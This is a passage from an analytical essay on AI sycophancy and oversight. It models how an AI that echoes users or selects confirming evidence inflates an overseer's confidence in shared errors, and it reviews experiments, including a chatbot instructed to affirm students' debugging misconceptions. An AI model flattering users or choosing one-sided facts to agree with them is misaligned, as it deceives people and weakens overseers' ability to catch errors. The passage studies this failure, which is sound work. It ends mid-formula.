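An AI that agrees with an overseer's existing opinion seems to add a second judgement in its favour. Premise 3 is that this agreement raises the overseer's confidence, and often it should. An overseer would be right to feel surer if a colleague who is usually right worked on the problem alone and reached the same answer. An AI's agreement deserves that weight only if the AI reached its answer independently.

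### What agreement is worth

Take a question with two possible answers. The overseer is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and neither influences the other. They agree when both are right, which has probability *pa*, and when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). So

P(right given agreement) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)).

Suppose the overseer is right 60% of the time and the AI 90%. Out of 100 questions, they will both be right on 54 and both wrong on 4. The overseer is therefore right on 54 of the 58 questions they agree on, or 93%. An expert who is right 90% of the time gains less from the same AI's agreement, which raises the expert's chance of being right from 90% to 99%.

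If the AI always echoes the overseer, they agree on all 100 questions, but the overseer is still right on only 60, so agreement should not raise the overseer's confidence. If the AI echoes in a fraction *e* of cases and otherwise answers independently with accuracy *a*, it agrees with a right opinion with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*a* and with a wrong one with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). When *e* is 0.3 and *a* is 0.9, these probabilities are 0.93 and 0.37, and the overseer should be 79% confident after agreement. Many of the echoes do no harm, because the AI would have given the same answer anyway. In about 13 of the 100 cases, the AI echoes an opinion it would otherwise have disagreed with. These cases of sycophantic agreement raise the number of shared errors from 4 to 15.

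| How the AI behaves | Both right, per 100 questions | Both wrong, per 100 questions | Confidence that agreement justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers independently | 54 | 4 | 93% |
| Never echoes, but errs only where the overseer does | 60 | 10 | 86% |
| Echoes in 30% of cases | 56 | 15 | 79% |
| Echoes in 50% of cases | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| Always echoes | 60 | 40 | 60% |

More answer options make agreement look like even stronger evidence. With four options, an overseer and an independent AI that are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. If errors spread evenly over the three wrong options, the two will match in only a third of those cases, and agreement justifies 98% confidence. An echoing AI matches the overseer's mistake every time, however many options there are, so adding options widens the gap between the confidence that agreement seems to justify and the confidence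 it actually justifies.

Errors don't spread evenly across the wrong answers, though. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared the wrong answers of language models and students on 3,202 four-option questions, of which students answered 60.5% correctly on average. When the models erred, they chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 33% expected by chance. Nobody had told the models what the students thought, so flattery doesn't explain the overlap.

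The second row of the table shows how shared misconceptions can make agreement weaker evidence, even when the AI never flatters. If all ten of the AI's errors fall among the overseer's forty, agreement justifies 86% confidence instead of 93%. That figure is an average over easy and misleading questions. If only 30% of overseers and 20% of the AI's answers are right on some topic, an overseer who finds the AI in agreement is right about 10% of the time, so agreement should make them less confident. An overseer who holds the misconception cannot know that they are facing such a question.

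### Why a reasonable overseer lets shared errors through

An AI's agreement can lift an overseer's confidence in a wrong answer above the threshold for accepting it. If the AI is independent and right 90% of the time, its agreement multiplies the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 0.9/0.1, or nine. Karl accepts answers when he is at least 75% confident. He rejected his four wrong answers because his confidence in them was 70%, 60%, 50% and 30%. If he believed that such an AI had independently given the same answers, his confidence would rise to 95%, 93%, 90% and 79%, and he would accept all four.

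To reject the same answers as before, Karl would have to raise his threshold to 96%. He hasn't reasoned badly, because if the AI is independent, he will usually be right when it agrees with him. But he will miss nearly all the errors they share, and if the AI only echoes him, he will miss them without having gained any evidence. Premise 3 therefore doesn't depend on automation bias or confirmation bias, though either could make the problem worse.

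### How people respond to being agreed with

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) measured how agreement from an AI affected the confidence of 81 laypeople who diagnosed patients from short symptom descriptions. For each of eight patients, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recommendation from what they believed was an AI, and then chose and rated again. The researchers had scripted the recommendations to confirm half of each person's choices and contradict the other half, with two or three sentences of reasons each time.

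When the AI confirmed people's diagnosis, their confidence rose, and they changed the diagnosis in 1.2% of trials (about four of 324). When it contradicted them, they changed the diagnosis in 45.7% of trials and took longer to decide, but their confidence barely changed. A warm, hesitating human voice and a flat mechanical one had indistinguishable effects. The experiment supports Premise 3, but it can't show how often people miss errors, because the researchers didn't score the diagnoses as right or wrong. Because every confirmation came with reasons, we also can't tell how much of the extra confidence came from the agreement alone.

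Röthlingshöfer and colleagues also review earlier research on advice between people. In one experiment, participants could adjust a bet on their own judgement after seeing a partner's, and agreement raised their confidence more than disagreement lowered it. A well-calibrated person whose partner usually agrees with them should do the opposite, because otherwise their confidence would rise on average just from asking. In the example with *p* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.9, agreement should add 33 points of confidence and disagreement should remove 46. In another experiment, people placed confidence in a "spurious consensus" of opinions that agreed because they were redundant.

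An AI's agreement can mislead experts too. In a study described in the same review, Rosbach and colleagues asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour in tissue samples. When the AI's figure agreed with a pathologist's flawed estimate, it reinforced the error, which the researchers call "false confirmation". Time pressure weakened the effect.

How sure the AI sounds also affects the overseer's confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), the average gap between people's confidence and the AI's stated confidence shrank from 7.9 points before they saw its advice to 3.0 afterwards, and it was smaller still when their final decisions agreed with the AI's. An assistant that endorses a mistake hesitantly should therefore do less harm than one that endorses it confidently.

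Confidence gained from an AI's agreement may outlast the conversation and make the mistake harder to correct. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from an AI's. People with the lowest confidence in their own answer adopted the AI's 81.8% of the time, and those with the highest did so 35.9% of the time. The analysis covers only 27 people, and their confidence was not manipulated, so the relation may not be causal. If it is, an overseer whom one AI has reassured about a mistake will be less likely to accept a correction from a second AI.

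### Growing surer without getting nearer the truth

Besides giving a verdict, an AI can supply evidence. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out what happens when it picks that evidence to suit the user. They imagine an ideal Bayesian, a reasoner who revises beliefs by the rules of probability. After seeing some data *d*₀, the reasoner gives each hypothesis *h* a probability p(*h* | *d*₀). The reasoner then picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with probability p(*h*\* | *d*₀), and tells the chatbot which one it is.

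An impartial chatbot ignores *h*\* and returns examples drawn from the world. As they accumulate, the hypothesis that predicts them best becomes the most probable, and if the reasoner is considering the true hypothesis, its probability approaches 1. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from those that *h*\* predicts. The reasoner doesn't know this and treats each example as if it came from the world.

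Let *Z*(*d*₁) be the probability that the reasoner gave to seeing the example *d*₁, which is the sum of p(*d*₁ | *h*) p(*h* | *d*₀) over all the hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the reasoner's new belief in *h* is p(*d*₁ | *h*) p(*h* | *d*₀) / *Z*(*d*₁). But *Z*(*d*₁) is also how often the sycophantic chatbot will produce that example, because it draws from whichever hypothesis the reasoner picks. In the average over all possible examples, *Z* therefore cancels:

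Σ *Z*(*d*₁) × p(*d*₁ | *h*) p(*h* | *d*₀) / *Z*(*d*₁) = Σ p(*d*₁ | *h*) p(*h* | *d*₀) = p(*h* | *d*₀).

The conversation leaves the average belief in each hypothesis unchanged but makes individuals more certain. If 100 reasoners each give 60% to a false hypothesis and 40% to the true one, about 60 of them will tell the chatbot the false hypothesis and 40 the true one. If each keeps to that choice and receives a long run of examples that fit it, 60 will end up nearly certain of something false and 40 nearly certain of the truth, though the group as a whole will be no better informed than before.

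Batista and Griffiths tested this with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They told 557 people online that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. If someone guessed "increases by 2", a chatbot told to confirm the guess might offer 8-10-12, and one told to disconfirm it might offer 2-8-14. Both sequences obey the true rule. A third version showed random even numbers from a prepared list, and the default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

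| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to validate people's thinking enthusiastically but none about sequences, 11.8% found the rule.

People with the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, and grew more confident. This is the clearest difference in discovery rates, though the comparison was exploratory. Several planned comparisons are weaker. Discovery rates did not differ significantly between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots. The default chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one, but the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test. The default and confirming chatbots did not differ significantly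 in discovery or confidence. Batista and Griffiths report that the two were statistically equivalent, but for discovery they counted any gap of up to 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is twice the gap between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots.

The results on confidence are much firmer. Among people who never found the rule, those with the confirming chatbot became 10.5 points more confident on average, and those with the disconfirming chatbot became 15.8 points less confident. Seven in ten of the people who saw random sequences also never found the rule, but average confidence in that group dropped so far that they must have lost much of theirs too. An overseer needs that doubt to reject a wrong answer. More people in the random-sequence group left before giving a final rating (16.1%, against 1.8% with the confirming chatbot), but not enough to account for a difference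 of over 60 points.

Random sequences may have helped more than disconfirming ones because a single counterexample can rule out one wrong rule but leave a similar one intact. For example, 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but suggests "increases in equal steps", while random sequences soon rule out both.

The puzzle is abstract, participants had nothing at stake, and most finished within six minutes. An overseer judging a contract or a program can draw on more knowledge than someone guessing a number rule. But the experiment isolates an effect that fact-checking would miss, because every sequence from the confirming chatbot was a true example of the rule. Similarly, an assistant could make the student with the overfitting forest more confident in the wrong diagnosis by saying only true things about underfitting.

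### Agreement as a measure of the adviser

The weight an overseer gives to an AI's agreement depends on how accurate they think the AI is. If nobody tells them which of its answers were right, they may judge its accuracy by how often it agrees with them. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) shows that this is rational. A Bayesian reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is will think better of it when its reports match what they already expected. In the paper's model, newspapers therefore slant their reports towards their readers' beliefs to gain a reputation for quality, even though this can leave everyone worse off. They slant their reports less when readers receive independent evidence about the truth.

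Agreement can also make an overseer more confident in an AI. Suppose an overseer thinks an AI is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). On a two-option question where the overseer is 90% sure, a good AI will agree with probability 0.82 and a useless one with probability 0.5. One agreement raises the overseer's estimate of the chance that the AI is good from 50% to 62%, and ten in a row raise it above 99%. An AI that always echoes the overseer would raise the estimate in the same way, because it would agree every time.

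Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out when agreement is a useful cue to an adviser's accuracy and when it misleads. If an overseer with accuracy *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* judge independently, they agree at a rate of *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). This rate rises with the adviser's accuracy, but it rises less when the overseer is less accurate. An expert who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate AI on 82% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on 58%. For an overseer who is right 60% of the time, the rates are 58% and 52%, and it would take hundreds of questions to tell the two AIs apart. Less skilled people are therefore worse at judging their advisers as well as their own answers.

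The researchers tested this in three experiments in which people judged which of two boxes contained more dots and then heard from virtual advisers. Only half of the participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was wrong. In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisers' answers were independent of the participants'. People rated the more accurate advisers as more competent, and feedback made no reliable difference, although the result in the group without feedback alone fell just short of significance.

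The second experiment, with another 46 people, separated accuracy from agreement. Each adviser was right either 80% or 60% of the time and agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time, in all four combinations. The inaccurate adviser who often agreed was set up to share five in six of the participant's errors, and the accurate adviser who often disagreed shared only one in six. Without feedback, people rated advisers who agreed more often as more competent, and their ratings showed no reliable relation to accuracy. Accuracy still had a small effect on how far advisers moved people's answers, but agreement had a larger one. Agreement raised the ratings even among people who received feedback. Advisers who usually agreed were also more influential when they disagreed, so people had formed a lasting opinion of them.

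In the third experiment, the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall, but one agreed more often when the participant was sure and another when the participant was unsure. With feedback, people gave the highest ratings to the adviser who agreed more when they were unsure, whose advice was more informative. Without feedback, they gave the highest ratings to the one who agreed more when they were sure, although the difference was reliable against only one of the other two advisers. When people are sure of an answer, they seem to count an adviser's agreement as a correct answer. This is sensible when confidence tracks accuracy, but on questions with a popular misconception, confidence can be highest among those who are wrong, and they would then favour the adviser who shares the misconception.

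People judge AI systems in a similar way. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. In the first 20 cases, most people tend to give the same answer with confidence, but that answer is wrong in six. Each participant worked with one of three models. Each model was right on 14 of the 20 cases, but they agreed with the popular answer on 8, 14 or all 20. The model that always agreed repeated all six popular errors, and the one that agreed least got those six cases right. Participants thought the models that agreed more often were more accurate. On ten further cases, all three models gave identical advice, but participants followed it more when it came from the model that had always agreed than from the one that had agreed least, even when the advice was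 wrong.

When Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 people and told them the model's overall accuracy after the first 20 cases, earlier agreement no longer affected how much they relied on the model. Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022), in *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, also found no clear effect of earlier agreement on reliance among 493 people who predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. The researchers had told everyone in advance that the model was well calibrated, which may have left people with less to infer from its agreement.

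But agreement made those participants more confident in their own ability, as long as they received no feedback. People whose model agreed with them on five of ten hard cases rated their confidence 0.38 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people whose model agreed on one. The further rise from five to nine agreements was smaller and less certain. For shared errors, this matters more than the lack of an effect on reliance, because an overseer who already holds the AI's answer only has to feel surer of themselves to let the error through, even if they don't rely on the AI.

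### What a wary overseer would need to know

An overseer who knows that chatbots flatter could give the AI's agreement less weight. How much less depends on how many times more likely the AI is to agree when the overseer is right than when they are wrong. This ratio is 9 for the independent AI in the table, about 2.5 for the one that echoes in 30% of cases, and 1 for the one that always echoes.

An overseer who rates one output at a time sees only that the AI agreed, which all of these AIs do often. If they consider every echo rate from zero to one equally likely, their best option is to assume a rate of 50%, in which case the AI's agreement raises their confidence from 60% to 72%. That is too low if the AI is honest and too high if it is echoing them. This adjustment also doesn't stop them from accepting wrong answers they were already fairly sure of. If they accept answers at 75% confidence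 and start out 70% sure of a wrong one, the AI's agreement will still raise their confidence to 80%, and they will accept it.

Published measurements narrow the range only a little. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, in which simple statements of opinion led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The rate varied from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. On the most favourable assumption, that a model always agrees with an overseer who is right, its agreement would justify raising an overseer's confidence from 60% to between 61% and 76%, depending on the model. Newer models may agree with incorrect beliefs less often, but an overseer who doesn't know the rate for their model can't tell which end of such a range applies.

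Counting how often the AI agrees over many outputs doesn't settle the matter either. Our overseer is right 60% of the time. An AI that is 90% accurate and echoes them in 30% of cases will agree with them on 71% of two-option questions, and so will an AI that tosses a coin and echoes them in 41% of cases. Agreement justifies 79% confidence in the first case and 60% in the second. The overseer could at least tell from the count that something is wrong, because an honest, independent AI would agree with them on no more than 60% of such questions. But to notice this, or to discount agreement correctly, they would have to know how often they are right, and the problem arose because they don't. If they believe they are right 90% of the time, they would expect 71% agreement from an independent AI that is about 76% accurate, so they will see no sign of flattery.

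In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated how well a perfect reasoner could do with more evidence. In each of 100 rounds, a user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question and a chatbot replies with one piece of information, which it sometimes chooses or invents to please the user. A wary user knows exactly how the chatbot flatters but not how often, and has to work out both the rate of flattery and the true answer from the replies. The researchers counted how often users became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

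Wary users did this much less often than naive ones. But when the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of its replies, they still did it more often than users of an impartial chatbot. At higher rates the flattery became easy to detect, and wary users stopped learning from the chatbot altogether. They had more trouble with a chatbot that invented nothing and only selected which true facts to mention, because selection is harder to detect. These users reasoned perfectly and had 100 replies to learn from, so a person rating a single answer should do worse.

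An overseer could look up the AI's accuracy, which was enough to stop Lu and Yin's participants from relying on agreement, but a test that doesn't mention anyone's opinion can't show how often the AI echoes people's opinions. An AI that scores 90% on such a test and echoes in 30% of cases would be right only 81% of the time when answering people who tell it what they think and are right 60% of the time. To find the ratio that the overseer needs, someone has to check how often the AI agrees with opinions known to be wrong. A developer can do this on questions with established answers and publish the result. But even the developer can't check whether the same ratio holds on harder questions, where nobody has an answer key and oversight matters most.

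## Experiments with AI that agrees with its users

Without an answer key, researchers can plant mistakes themselves so that they know when a chatbot has endorsed a user's error, even though the user doesn't. Bo and colleagues, who planted the fault in the overfitting forest, ran the experiment that comes closest to showing non-expert overseers errors that they share with the AI.

### Eight planted faults and two chatbots

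The 24 participants were undergraduates at one university who described themselves as familiar with machine learning but not expert in it. They averaged about three correct answers on a five-question screening quiz. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to debug each of two programs, the random forest and a logistic regression (a simpler statistical model) that predicted wine quality. Each program had four planted faults. One fault in the wine program was that the measurements were on very different scales, which hampers this kind of model. Each student used a different chatbot for each program, and the researchers balanced the order and the pairings of chatbots with programs.

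Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another instance of the model with access to the solutions read the student's question and listed the misconceptions behind it. One chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs even if flawed, and never to correct them or hint at a better answer. The other had no such instructions, and the list of misconceptions was enough to make it correct them.

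The researchers then checked whether the chatbots differed only when the user was mistaken. They asked both chatbots 80 questions based on misconceptions and 80 open-ended questions, such as what a particular setting controls, and had GPT-4o compare the replies. On the questions based on misconceptions, GPT-4o judged the agreeing chatbot more validating 90% of the time. It judged the correcting chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the agreeing chatbot more accurate 23% of the time. On the open-ended questions, the chatbots did not differ reliably on either measure. The agreeing chatbot therefore gave worse help mainly where the student was already wrong, so its bad answers were largely errors that the student shared.

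The researchers asked students to write down what they thought was wrong with each program and to base their questions to the chatbot on those ideas, so that their misconceptions would show. In pilot tests, students who only asked what was wrong with the code had revealed little about their beliefs, and the two chatbots behaved alike.

Bo and colleagues scored each repaired program by how much of the possible improvement the student had achieved:

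relative improvement = (*F*(student) − *F*(faulty)) / (*F*(fixed) − *F*(faulty)),

where *F* is the program's score on fresh data. A student who achieved nothing would get 0%, and one who matched the researchers' own repairs would get 100%. Students averaged 49.3% with the correcting chatbot and 4.8% with the agreeing one. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap (p = 0.003), and 4.8% is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement at all. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 41 points for the correcting chatbot and 63 for the agreeing one. So wide a spread around so low an average means that some students left the program worse than they had found it.

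Students asked misconceived questions and followed advice at similar rates with both chatbots, but the advice was different. Over-reliance, in which the student made a wrong change on the chatbot's advice, occurred in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeing chatbot and 3% with the correcting one. One student asked a misconceived question about the wine program, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and then spent several turns trying to get that code to run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

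The effect on beliefs was smaller than the effect on the programs. Before and after each task, students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program, from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The correcting chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, and the agreeing chatbot left them almost unchanged. Neither changed beliefs that were already right. Students using the agreeing chatbot therefore kept their misconceptions but did not become surer of them, although Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions. Students also did not report that the agreeing chatbot had made them significantly more confident in their ideas than the correcting one had. Premise 3 predicts a rise in confidence, so this experiment gives it little support, although 24 people are too few to rule out a moderate rise.

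The gap between 4.8% and 49.3% probably exaggerates the harm sycophancy does in ordinary use. The correcting chatbot had help from a model that had the solutions, whereas an ordinary assistant would have to spot the misconception unaided. The agreeing chatbot had stricter instructions to agree than the chatbots most users are likely to encounter. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbots may amplify the effect.

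### What the students noticed

After both tasks, the interviewers asked students whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots, without suggesting that there was one.

| What the student described | Students |
|---|---|
| A difference related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas | 7 |
| Some other difference, such as tone, formatting or depth of explanation | 5 |
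| No difference | 12 |

Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) therefore described nothing related to sycophancy. With so few students, the share of similar students who would notice it could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 49%. The interviews may also underestimate this share, because the students had spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot, and many who at first reported no difference came up with one when the interviewer pressed them. However, having two chatbots to compare may have made sycophancy easier to notice, and an overseer usually sees only one.

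Students did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness or reliability. But they thought that they had improved the program more with the correcting chatbot, that it had offered more alternative ideas, and that they had been more engaged. These were three of eight ratings, and none of the three differences would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

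Students who sensed that things had gone badly often blamed themselves. One thought their work with the agreeing chatbot had suffered because they had asked it uninformed questions. Another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any. Even a student who noticed that it "just validated my ideas" added that their own prompting might have been the cause. Novices expect to do badly at a hard task, so a poor result gives them little reason to suspect their assistant.

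The seven students who noticed the chatbot's agreeableness did not catch their errors as a result, and none of them said that it had misled them. One of them had made a series of unhelpful changes with the chatbot's agreement, and said in the interview that it "just said my thoughts are right".

The agreeing chatbot seems to have harmed frequent AI users less. In Bo and colleagues' statistical model, it lowered average scores on the 12 statements by about 22 points for infrequent users and about 4 points for frequent users, compared with the correcting chatbot. The researchers suggest that people learn to cope with sycophancy through experience. However, their model has no separate term for frequent use, so the estimate may partly reflect frequent users learning more from any chatbot. Most frequent users also didn't describe the sycophancy, and they were no more likely to do so than infrequent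 users.

The student who dismissed the warning about overfitting had received it from the chatbot that corrected users, so even an assistant that never flattered would leave some misconceptions in place.

Familiarity with machine learning did not predict which seven of the 24 participants noticed the sycophancy, but this is very little evidence about whether expertise helps. The analysis used five predictors on this small sample, and its estimate for familiarity is compatible with a large effect in either direction. All the participants were also novices, so even the most knowledgeable had little expertise.

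### Approval and accuracy

The students' ratings did not distinguish a good chatbot from a bad one. In a larger study, people gave lower ratings to the version of a model that was better at sticking to the truth. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by varying its instructions. The objective version was told to judge claims on their merits and respectfully hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The softly sycophantic version was told to be supportive and to disagree only gently. The strongly sycophantic version was told to agree even at the expense of accuracy. The default version had no special instructions.

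Naveed and Fain first tested the four versions without human participants. They asked each version general-knowledge questions without indicating what the user thought. A simulated user also repeatedly pressed each version to change its answers to a different set of questions, which tempt people into common falsehoods. Finally, they described the same quarrels from each party's point of view to see how often a version told both parties that they were not at fault.

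| Version | Right on neutral questions | Right after pressure | Cleared both parties to a quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Softly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The four versions did about equally well on neutral questions but differed enormously in how readily they gave up a right answer.

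The researchers then recruited 200 people. Each used one version to discuss three policy proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They also rated it lower than both sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction. The default was already agreeable, and making it more so did not reliably change any of these ratings, including trust in the strongly sycophantic version.

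The participants were not knowingly rewarding wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answer and the accuracy figures came from separate tests they never saw. The instructions changed the model's manner as well as its readiness to agree, so participants may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. The study shows that people can prefer a less accurate version of a model, but not how they would rate an answer that repeated their own mistake.

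One result bears on the doubt overseers need to have about their own opinions. People became less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version of the AI, compared with 3.6% with the default version. The evidence for this difference is fairly strong, but the test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple testing (p = 0.056).

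In a separate experiment, 198 people drafted two complaint emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the softly sycophantic one. An automated grader with no information about which version gave the feedback found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. Naveed and Fain suggest that the task may have been too easy for better feedback to matter. In the debugging study, where students could not manage alone, bad advice did much more harm.

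### Whether an agreeing AI seems impartial

Overseers who mistake a sycophantic AI for an impartial adviser will give its agreement too much weight. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone who had described a quarrel on a Reddit forum, where users had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either that person or the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

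People whose adviser agreed with them rated themselves 1.0 to 2.0 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They also rated the quality of the adviser's replies 9% to 15% higher. In the imagined quarrels, participants wrote a message to the other person. Half of the messages written after an agreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% after a disagreeing one. An apology may be mere politeness, but agreement does not seem to remove everyone's doubts.

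Participants often called the agreeing AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". In a preprint with the same title, which covers two of the three experiments, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) add that people mentioned objectivity about as often when the AI had disagreed with them. So agreement didn't make the AI seem objective, but it didn't make people doubt its objectivity either. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, agreement had more effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective.

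The same experiment tested whether distrusting AI makes people less susceptible to its agreement. Participants read identical replies, but some believed a person had written them and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted it less and thought its replies were worse, but its agreement influenced them just as much. A particular endorsement from an AI could therefore sway even an overseer who is sceptical of AI in general.

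Rathje and colleagues found a sharper contrast when the subject was politics. Across the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, 3,285 people viewed sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. The first experiment had 1,083 participants in four groups, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their views, questioned them or had no special instructions, and the fourth talked about cats and dogs. Political disagreement may look like bias partly because it suggests that the chatbot is on the other side. People have less reason to suspect partisanship when an AI tells them that their random forest is overfitting.

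In the third of these experiments, some chatbots supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed with users. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in certainty, and validation for most of the enjoyment. This fits Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, in which true but selected examples were enough to keep people confident. An overseer who had learned to ignore compliments could therefore still become more certain after seeing one-sided facts.

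Comparing an agreeing AI only with a disagreeing one cannot show which of the two caused a difference between their users. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, using an extra step to remove validating language from the model's replies. In their three-week study, 1,364 people either discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. Those with the sycophantic AI felt surer of their views than those with the challenging one, but not significantly surer than those with the neutral one.

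This suggests that part of the difference between agreeing and disagreeing AIs comes from disagreement lowering confidence. In the medical-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, the pattern was the opposite: confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement. Laypeople guessing at a diagnosis may have more room to gain confidence than people describing their own lives. If agreement itself adds confidence, overseers will miss shared errors that they would have doubted alone. If it only leaves their confidence unchanged, they will catch as many as they would have caught alone, which may still be few.

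### How people come to notice

When asked, people can often tell that an AI is siding with them. In the three-week study, participants rated how much their AI had validated and challenged them, and their ratings matched the instructions it had been given. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Some people preferred the challenging AI, and they were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

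Other users run their own tests. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and analysed how people there said they had detected sycophancy.

| Cue or test | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Replies that open with "Perfect" or "Beautiful" | The model's manner, whether or not the answer is right |
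| Deliberate mistakes | The founder of a start-up proposed bad business ideas, and ChatGPT supported all of them | How readily the model endorses errors that the user can recognise |
| Pretending to be someone else | A user put a case to ChatGPT as though they were another person | Whether the answer depends on who seems to be asking |
| Inconsistency | ChatGPT gave opposite answers about medicine or car repairs at different times | Answers that follow the user's wording instead of the evidence |
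| Other sources | Claude or Gemini criticised what ChatGPT had praised | Errors that the other source does not share |

The founder's test informally measures how often an AI agrees with opinions known to be wrong, which a wary overseer needs to know. It is more informative than watching for flattery, but the founder had to recognise the ideas as bad, so the test covers only mistakes that the overseer would not make. Asking as someone else or consulting another source requires less knowledge, but users have to think of doing it, and they have little reason to when an answer matches their own. These posts come from people who were already suspicious, so they can't show how many users never become so.

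The interviews by Bo and colleagues suggest that general suspicion does not always help people notice sycophancy. When the interviewers raised the subject of overly agreeable chatbots, 12 of the 24 students described chatbots they had used elsewhere that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree. Eight of those 12 had not described this behaviour in the chatbots they had just been using. These eight knew about sycophancy but failed to recognise it during a difficult task. One student explained that "if you're so stuck in your head", you carry on down the same path and don't notice.

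An effusive tone can reveal sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues describe experimental evidence that agreement lowers trust when the chatbot is also very friendly, because users find the combination insincere. Participants' comments in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), which tested chatbots that shifted their stance towards the user's, are consistent with this. One person whose chatbot also paid compliments objected that an AI which always agrees might not challenge people to think critically. Another, whose chatbot had a neutral manner, thought it "totally fine for an AI to adjust" if the user has valid arguments. But people who are mistaken usually think their arguments are valid, so they can take plainly worded agreement with their error for a fair concession.

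People who distrust a warm tone may still be swayed by an AI that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues gave some participants replies in the style of a close friend and others the same content in a machine-like style. The style slightly affected how much participants trusted the AI's integrity, but had no detectable effect on how much its agreement convinced them that they were in the right.

### How far annotators agree

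Sycophancy is hard to recognise even for people whose task is to look for it. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, compared human labels for conversations in which a simulated user presses a model for a favourable answer. The scale runs from 1 (no failure) to 4 (a failure that is central to the reply or persists). They measured agreement between the annotators with a weighted kappa,

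κ = 1 − (Σ *w* *O*) / (Σ *w* *E*).

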